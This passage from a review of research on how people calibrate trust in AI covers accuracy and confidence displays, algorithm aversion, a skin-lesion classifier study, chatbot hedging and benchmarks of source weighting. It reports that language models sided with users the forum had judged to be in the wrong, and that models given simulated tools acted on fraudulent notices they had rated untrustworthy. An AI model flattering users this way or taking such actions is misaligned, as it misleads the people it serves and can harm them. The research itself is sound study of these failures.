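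In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right in each half. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy, and told others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made the same predictions for all 40 dates. People who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching in the first half, but only about 1% after participants had seen the model's results. Paying 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

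The second experiment, with 757 people, told participants that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. If the model then got every prediction in the first half right, people told 90% continued to follow it more than people told 60%. If it got only 55% right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half and gave everyone the same predictions in the second. People followed the model more if it had done better in the first half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

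Participants seem to have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, they followed it more after the feedback, even if they had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Only 3.4% had done as well as the model. There was an exception in the second experiment. When the model's stated accuracy was 90% but it got 55% right, people did not follow it more, even if they had done worse than the model.

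People also notice very large differences in accuracy without a stated figure. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants' behaviour showed the most trust in classifiers that were 97% accurate, less in those that were 76% accurate and the least in those that were 3% accurate. But a stated figure can raise trust when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to detect deception with a machine's help. People followed the machine more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, but the effect of the 50% figure almost disappeared when the researchers explained it as a frequency.

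### Confidence in each prediction

A confidence figure for each answer might help a doctor decide which of a model's answers to doubt, which an average accuracy cannot do. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then chose between their own answer and a model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

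People switched to the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but only if they were shown the confidence figures. Without the figures, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same for participants who had to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer.

Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right about 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. Replacing its low-confidence answers with their own would therefore have made the results worse. Confidence figures can improve decisions only if people have information that the model lacks. The researchers tried to give people this advantage by hiding marital status from the model in half the conditions, but its accuracy barely fell. With nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment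 could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

Showing people a model's confidence does not always stop them from following its wrong recommendations. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars. People followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right unaided, and even when the system displayed low confidence. Videos about the system's data, design, performance and predictions made people follow both right and wrong recommendations more often.

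Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied all three cues together, again using predictions about speed dating. Their 1,224 participants learned that a model had been 60% or 90% accurate in tests, and it then got 55% or 95% of the first 20 predictions right. Its confidence was between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for the others. The table shows how much each cue affected trust in the last 20 predictions, which were the same for everyone. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the groups' averages differed by half the typical spread between people.

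| Measure of trust | High rather than low confidence | Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.77 |

Higher stated confidence made people say a prediction was more likely to be right, but it didn't make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also think the confidence figure may have served as an anchor, because participants gave their own belief on the same 0-to-1 scale.

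This experiment and the census experiment tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues showed each person a mixture of confident and doubtful predictions, so the confidence figures helped people decide which predictions to trust. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw a generally confident model with people who saw a less confident one. When a model is always at least 80% confident, people have less reason to treat one prediction differently from another.

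### After a visible error

Seeing a model make mistakes can lead people to prefer a less accurate forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast the percentile rank of real past students among their classmates. Some first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model along with the true results, others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, and the rest saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

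The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and participants' own forecasts by about 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 out of 5 among people who had seen only its forecasts, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. People who saw their own, larger errors did not become reliably less confident in themselves.

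The pattern was similar when people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it.

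People may have been right to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and people who then saw it miss by 23 percentiles learned something true about its accuracy. But they went wrong in comparing the model with the human. After seeing the model's results, they were about equally confident in both, and most chose the human.

In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, feedback made people follow the model more. The form of the feedback may explain the difference. A percentile forecast is rarely exactly right, so participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the model make an error almost every time. Yin and colleagues' participants saw only the model's overall accuracy beside their own, which was usually lower. They could also accept some predictions and reject others, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make one choice for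 all ten students. Having some control does seem to help, since people in a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system's mistakes reported trusting it less than people who did not. Whether the system's accuracy changed during the experiment had no detectable effect on their trust. Correcting the mistakes may have made people pay more attention to them, though the experiment did not test this.

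### The skin-lesion study

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested people's trust in a classifier much like the family doctor's. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their 418 participants were members of the UK public, selected to match the population by sex, age and region, though two thirds had a degree.

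Each participant judged the classifier's results for 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph had a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma. A second score rated the prediction's reliability by how well the photograph fitted the classifier's training data. A coloured map showed which areas had influenced the result.

Before starting, participants received one of five introductions:

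| Group | What the introduction included |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result |

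Ventura and colleagues expected the limitations group to have the best-calibrated trust and everyone's calibration to improve with experience. They also divided participants among five sets of 15 photographs. Every set included at least one melanoma the classifier caught, one it missed, one false alarm and one harmless lesion it correctly classified, but the classifier did better on some sets than on others.

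For each photograph, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best won a £1.50 bonus. Participants also completed the Trust in AI Scale before and after the task. The researchers compared all these ratings with six benchmarks, including the classifier's overall accuracy and its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the photographs each participant had seen.

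In this study, "experienced accuracy" means the classifier's accuracy on the 15 photographs a participant saw. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they could judge this accuracy only from the photographs, the scores and the maps.

The ratings were fairly high, averaging 70 for trust and trustworthiness combined and 72 for estimated accuracy. People hardly distinguished between the three questions. The correlations were 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy. Answering three similar sliders for every photograph may have encouraged people to give similar answers. Still, any one of these ratings provided most of the information in the other two.

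The introductions made little difference. Trust in the predictions differed reliably only between the limitations group, which averaged 73, and the low-information group, which averaged 67, so the people who had learned about the classifier's weaknesses trusted it more. The warning may not have been the reason, because the full-disclosure group saw the same kinds of examples without the warning and averaged 71, which was not reliably different from either group. Calibration differed reliably between the limitations and low-information groups on only three of the six benchmarks. These results are thin support for Ventura and colleagues' first hypothesis, which they consider partly confirmed.

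Scores on the Trust in AI Scale after the task depended even less on what people had seen, with the set of photographs explaining 0.2% of the variance. Adding background characteristics, such as knowledge and propensity to trust, to the statistical model raised this to about 17%, but propensity to trust was the only one of these characteristics with a reliable effect.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 photographs. Trust fell slightly as the task went on, but this trend was no longer reliable once they accounted for the introductions. They also tried to model how far trust was from the benchmarks at each step, but could not get dependable estimates, so the study did not test improvement in calibration very directly. Participants also received no feedback, so they had little to learn from.

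Participants' trust in the predictions was closest to the accuracy they experienced. In all five groups, average trust differed significantly from every other benchmark but not from this one. Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be due to chance. If people rate most programs about 70, their trust will match the accuracy of any program that is right about 70% of the time, whether or not they have noticed how well it works.

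### A problem with the measure of calibration

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that people seemed to notice how well the classifier did on their own set of photographs. Differences between sets explained only 6.4% of the variance in raw trust in the predictions, but an average of 30.6% of the variance in the distance between that trust and the benchmarks. However, most of the benchmarks also differ from set to set, so some of the larger figure may come from differences in the benchmarks rather than in people's trust.

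Suppose one group sees a set of 15 photographs in which the classifier gets 12 right (80%), another group sees a set in which it gets 9 of 15 right (60%), and everyone gives a trust rating of 80. The distance between trust and experienced accuracy is then 0 in the first group and 20 in the second. The set explains all of the variation in distance, even though trust is the same in both groups and nobody noticed any difference between the sets.

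The study's own figures give an idea of how large this effect could be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of trust between sets was 0.032, and the remaining standard deviation was 0.122. The share of variance that the set explains is therefore:

0.032² ÷ (0.032² + 0.122²) = 0.064

Now suppose that trust did not differ between sets at all, and that distance is simply trust minus the benchmark. All the variation between sets would then come from the benchmark. If the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.081 between sets, the share would be:

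0.081² ÷ (0.081² + 0.122²) = 0.306

A standard deviation of about 8 percentage points would therefore be enough to produce the whole 31%. That is not much, since one extra error in 15 photographs lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. Precision and recall depend on fewer photographs, so they can vary even more. The calculation would change somewhat if the researchers ignored whether trust was above or below the benchmark, but the problem would remain.

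The 6.4% is better evidence because it comes from the ratings alone. It suggests that trust differed between the sets, but not that people trusted the classifier more on the sets where it was more accurate. The sets also differed in the scores and maps that people saw, which could have affected trust whether or not the predictions were right. A more direct test would check whether average trust rises with accuracy across many more than five sets.

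### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct for errors in an AI system's stated confidence if they find out each time whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move on a screen for a second. An AI system then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether it was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful cue. The AI system was right half the time.

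| How the AI system stated its confidence | Correct judgements in the first 10 trials | Correct judgements in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence when it was wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

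Here *c* is the confidence that the system states, and *v* is how likely the person thinks the system is to be right. The person's baseline trust is *b*, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 thinks the system is exactly as likely to be right as it states. After each trial, *b* and *w* change in proportion to how wrong the person's estimate was. On average, participants started with *b* at about 0.6, so they took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right.

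People can correct for an overconfident system by lowering *b*. If the system's confidence is reversed, they need a negative *w*, which many people never reached. In that condition, 44% of participants got at most 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. By the end, their average *w* was close to zero, so they had mostly learned to ignore the confidence figure but not to treat higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

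The conditions for learning were unusually good. The system's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that someone using it perfectly would have made correct judgements 97% of the time. The way the researchers generated the figures implies that an answer with 60% confidence in the standard condition was right about 96% of the time. Real classifiers seldom separate right from wrong so cleanly. Doctors may also wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may never get one for lesions they leave alone.

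Having people answer before they see the system's suggestion might also improve reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants received no feedback. Answering first led people to accept more wrong suggestions, although earlier studies had suggested it would lead them to accept fewer. People's reported trust was also only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with the system. The first result seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' advice that people should make some predictions themselves before using a model. But participants in Yin's study also learned how accurate they and the model had been, and without that feedback people cannot compare the two.

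*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a tool that continually estimates a user's trust in an AI system and the system's trustworthiness, and displays warnings based on the gap between the two. Only 15 people tried it, five in each of three scenarios, which is too few to establish whether it improves decisions.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses an algorithm to estimate when a person should rely on a model. In data from one of Lu and Yin's 2021 experiments, the algorithm's estimates lowered the paper's measure of miscalibration by 86% to 90%. This suggests that calibration could improve a lot, but reanalysing old data cannot show whether people would follow the algorithm's advice. They might over-trust or ignore it, as they do with the original model. Results from other methods are mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which seeing the steps a language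 model took to reach a decision made people more critical but also overloaded them, and did not improve the results people and the model achieved together.

### What a few cases can show

Yin and colleagues warn that a model's results on a few cases may be a poor guide to how it will usually perform. If a model has accuracy *p* and someone sees it handle *n* randomly chosen cases, the standard error of the accuracy they observe is:

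√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model is 80% accurate, the standard error of its observed accuracy over 20 cases is about 9 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many cases. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the true accuracy when the observed accuracy is 80%.

| Correct answers | Compatible true accuracies |
|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
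| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

Small samples are especially poor for comparing models. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate, and a person sees each handle 15 different cases. The worse model will do at least as well as the better one about 30% of the time. Recall is even harder to judge. If the cases are skin lesions and only 4 of the 15 are melanomas, each missed melanoma lowers recall by 25 percentage points. Checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also takes more cases, because 15 cases spread evenly over five confidence levels leave only three at each.

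But a small sample can be strong evidence when the difference is large. A model that is 90% accurate gets 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so someone who sees 16 right answers has little reason to reject a stated accuracy of 90%. It gets 11 or fewer right only about once in 17,000 such samples, so someone who sees that result should suspect that the stated figure is wrong or that the new cases are unlike the old ones.

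Yin and colleagues' participants behaved roughly like this in the first two experiments. They still gave some weight to the stated accuracy after the model got 80% right, but little or none after it got 55% right. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that their own participants relied too heavily on 20 cases. In half of their conditions, however, a model with a stated accuracy of 90% got 55% of those cases right, or one with a stated accuracy of 60% got 95% right. Both results would be extremely unlikely if the stated figures applied to the new cases, so participants had good reason to rely on the accuracy they observed.

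In ordinary use the differences are often smaller, and chance can easily mislead people. Suppose one doctor uses the melanoma classifier on ten patients with light skin, for whom it is 95% accurate, and another uses it on ten patients with dark skin, for whom it is 80% accurate. Even if both doctors find out whether each classification was correct, there is a 40% chance that the first will see at least one error and an 11% chance that the second will see none. If visible errors put doctors off as they did the participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, the first doctor could give up on the classifier and the second could keep trusting it, even though it is more accurate for the first doctor's patients.

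## How the wording of a chatbot's answer affects trust

A skin-lesion classifier does one job, so its manufacturer can state how often it is right and show a confidence figure beside each result. A chatbot answers questions on subjects as different as moles and contract law, so a single accuracy figure would mean little. Most chatbots show no error rate. Users have mainly the answer itself to judge by, and language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

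*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. Some participants saw a question about the recommended dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day. The incorrect one gave 500 mg in almost identical sentences, with the same closing advice to consult a healthcare professional. Others saw right or wrong advice about a snake plant, or a right or wrong solution to a physics problem. Across the three topics, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the incorrect answers 3.63.

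Help from a model can also make people too sure of their own conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Those without help were unsure of their judgements, while those who read a model's explanations or retrieved passages were more confident, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

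When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to its chosen option is a fairly good guide to whether that option is right, but users don't normally see this probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches people who read only the model's explanation.

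The researchers used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions with short answers. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. The 301 participants in the two main experiments each read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

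The researchers compared both sets of probabilities with the correct answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' and the model's expected calibration error. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROC scores, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
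| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model wrote the explanations. On the exam questions, readers' calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mostly because they overestimated its accuracy, but on the trivia questions it was only slightly larger.

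The choice of questions also affected readers' calibration. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to get an even spread across the model's confidence levels. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected questions correctly, compared with about 85% of the wider sample. A reader who expected 85% would have been well calibrated for ordinary trivia questions but overconfident in the experiment. The selection can't fully explain readers' miscalibration, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected exam questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

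### Longer answers and matched wording

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. Some explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and others were only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers' confidence rose with each step up in the certainty the chatbot expressed. It also rose with length, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentences, and Steyvers and colleagues found moderate evidence of no difference between the two. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy.

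Some of the extra text was nonsense. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 chose the correct answer, velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its real confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. They kept only the ratings where the wording a participant saw followed this rule. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows.

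This was a simulation, so nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

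Matching the wording did not make participants' answers to the exam questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of those questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, knowing when to doubt the model did little to help people who had no better answer of their own.

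Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more certain than their probabilities justify. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow may be text that supports that answer. The study did not test either idea. All three models are now old, so the gaps may differ for current ones.

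### "I'm not sure, but…"

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt when they are deciding whether to rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many opening phrases, including these:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
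| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People relied on answers worded "I would answer it's" about two thirds of the time, even though the phrase makes no claim to certainty, so they may read an answer without a hedge as fairly confident. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each comes from only about 25 judgements.

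Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressions of uncertainty lead to better decisions. Their 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some saw answers with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…"), some saw answers with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…"), and some saw answers without hedges. Hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

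People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Participants could follow links to sources, which may be why doubt improved their answers but not those of people in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

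Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is a reason to test the exact wording before using it, as Kim, Liao and colleagues recommend. The result doesn't establish that hedging with "I" works better than hedging with "it", because one effect can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably from each other.

The 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues found much smaller effects. Some participants saw a high or low confidence label under the answer, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and some saw a sentence in the answer about whether sources agreed. Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. This effect was small, but as large as the effect of whether the answer was correct.

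The difference in design probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier studies. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw 40 answers, and in the second experiment they could compare answers with different levels of stated certainty. Warren and colleagues showed each participant only one answer. The experiments on numerical confidence in census predictions and speed dating differed in a similar way.

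People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could therefore mislead some users.

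### Flattery

Flattery is a sharper test than hedging of whether trust follows quality, because a hedge is meant to indicate accuracy and flattery is not. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

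The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how approval changed participants' ratings, in points on a scale of 0 to 7 for trust and 1 to 7 for everything else.

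| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
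| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the first two experiments, people trusted the source of the approving reply more, even though that reply was the worse one by the forum's standard. Part of the increase in moral trust is unsurprising, because the scale includes questions about whether the system is considerate and has goodwill. But performance trust, which covers being dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, also rose. In the first experiment, the researchers also rewrote some replies in the tone of a close friend. The change in tone had no clear overall effect on trust, so agreement seems to have mattered more than friendliness.

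Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the approving model as for the disapproving one. In the second experiment, half of the participants believed that a human had written the reply. They trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected participants' view of the conflict about equally whether they thought a human or a model had written it. Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on moral advice.

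The live chats are harder to interpret because neither version of GPT-4o had to consider whether the user was actually at fault. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some of the disapproval may therefore have been unfair, which would have given people good reason to trust the disapproving version less.

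Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people trust approving replies more than condemning ones, but they don't measure how much more people trust flattery than a balanced reply.

The results still suggest that a company that trains a model to win users' approval may teach it to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update whose training had relied on user approval, after a public backlash against its sycophancy. The problem predates that update, since an earlier version of GPT-4o wrote the flattering replies in the first two experiments. The backlash is evidence that people can turn against flattery when it becomes obvious. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one reply or one conversation, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

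### Automated scores and human ratings

If users' ratings can reward flattery, an automated score might seem a better measure of whether a chatbot deserves trust. Researchers would then need to show that the score reflects something people care about. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to do this for a benchmark of how models weigh new information. It tests three principles:

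1. A model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
2. It should change its answer more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth.
3. It should keep an answer that is already correct.

The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a particular news site gives another number, and ask again. Suppose the question is how many pupils per teacher a country had in 1984, and the correct answer is 40. The model first answers 50, is told that a site gives 80, and changes its answer to 60, a move of 10. Its first answer was off by 10 and the site's claim is off by 40, so the claim's "improvement" is 10 − 40 = −30. The score for the second principle is the rank correlation, over many such trials, between how far the model moves and the claim's improvement.

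In nearly 670,000 trials, 13 models did little better than chance on the first two principles. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models did better on the second principle but not on the first.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also described the principles to 299 American users of language models, selected to match the population by age and sex. For each principle, most participants agreed with it and said they would trust and use a model less for violating it. This is useful evidence that the benchmark tests something people want, but it does not show that people trust higher-scoring models more, because participants did not use or rate any of the 13 models.

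*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's judgements with human ratings more directly, though the ratings measure the trustworthiness of texts, not trust in an AI system. Four language models wrote short narratives about topics such as health and elections. GPT-4o-mini gave each text a credibility score from 0 to 1 and judged whether it was shareable. It accepted the 76% of texts that scored at least 0.60 and were judged shareable. On a five-point scale, human raters rated the accepted texts only 0.287 points more trustworthy than the rejected ones.

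The model's verdict was therefore a weak predictor of people's opinions. But most of the rejected texts had failed on shareability, not credibility, so the credibility score alone might have predicted those opinions better than this comparison suggests.

A model's ratings may not predict its own behaviour. In another part of the study, Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate false notices, such as fraudulent requests for payment, and then asked them to act on the notices with simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model.

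### What people say would lower their trust

The 299 users in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study predicted how they would react to a failing that the researchers had explained to them. In ordinary use, nobody explains it, and a user who sees the chatbot's final answer can't tell whether a fringe website influenced it as much as a reputable newspaper would have. People may sincerely object to this behaviour but lose no trust when it happens.

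What people say they want from a chatbot can also be a poor guide to what affects them. In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked its answers. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot less than people who saw labels. That could be a sensible reaction, since about half of the percentage group saw 30%, which may sound worse than "low confidence".

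Learning that an answer was wrong had a much larger effect on trust than any label. After the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen a statement of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The kind of label people had seen no longer made a detectable difference. Trust fell somewhat further on average after high stated confidence than after low, perhaps partly because high confidence had improved people's first impressions.

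This probably exaggerates the effect of one error in everyday use. Participants had seen only one answer, so a single mistake meant that the chatbot had been wrong every time. The survey included only people who used AI at least once a month, and 81% of them had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. These people still used AI despite the errors, but the survey would have missed anyone who had stopped because of them.

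People can detect errors in a chatbot's references if they check them. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Citing sources was among the tasks for which they trusted ChatGPT least, yet their confidence in its references correlated most strongly with their overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

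The correlation could also run the other way. Perhaps only students who trust ChatGPT in general trust it with references, whereas if nearly all students trust it with a task, their answers about that task would hardly distinguish them. One postgraduate interviewed for the study had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it for more complex work when he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

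## Whether fairer or more explainable systems are trusted more

*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people it makes decisions about. A chatbot user can ignore an answer they doubt, but a loan applicant usually can't ignore the result of a bank's screening program. Subjects often know little about the system and may find its decisions hard to contest. Developers hope to earn their trust by explaining individual decisions and by making systems fairer, which they check by comparing error rates or selection rates between groups. Experiments on both approaches have had mixed results, partly because people's idea of a fair decision includes things that the metrics leave out.

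### The same decisions from a person and a program

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tested whether people judge a prediction differently when they think a machine made it. Each of the 179 participants, all in the United States, read descriptions of five male and five female loan applicants, along with a prediction of how likely each applicant was to repay. All participants saw the same predictions, but some read that a "credit analyst" had made them and others that a "statistical model" had. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, then learned whether the applicant had repaid.

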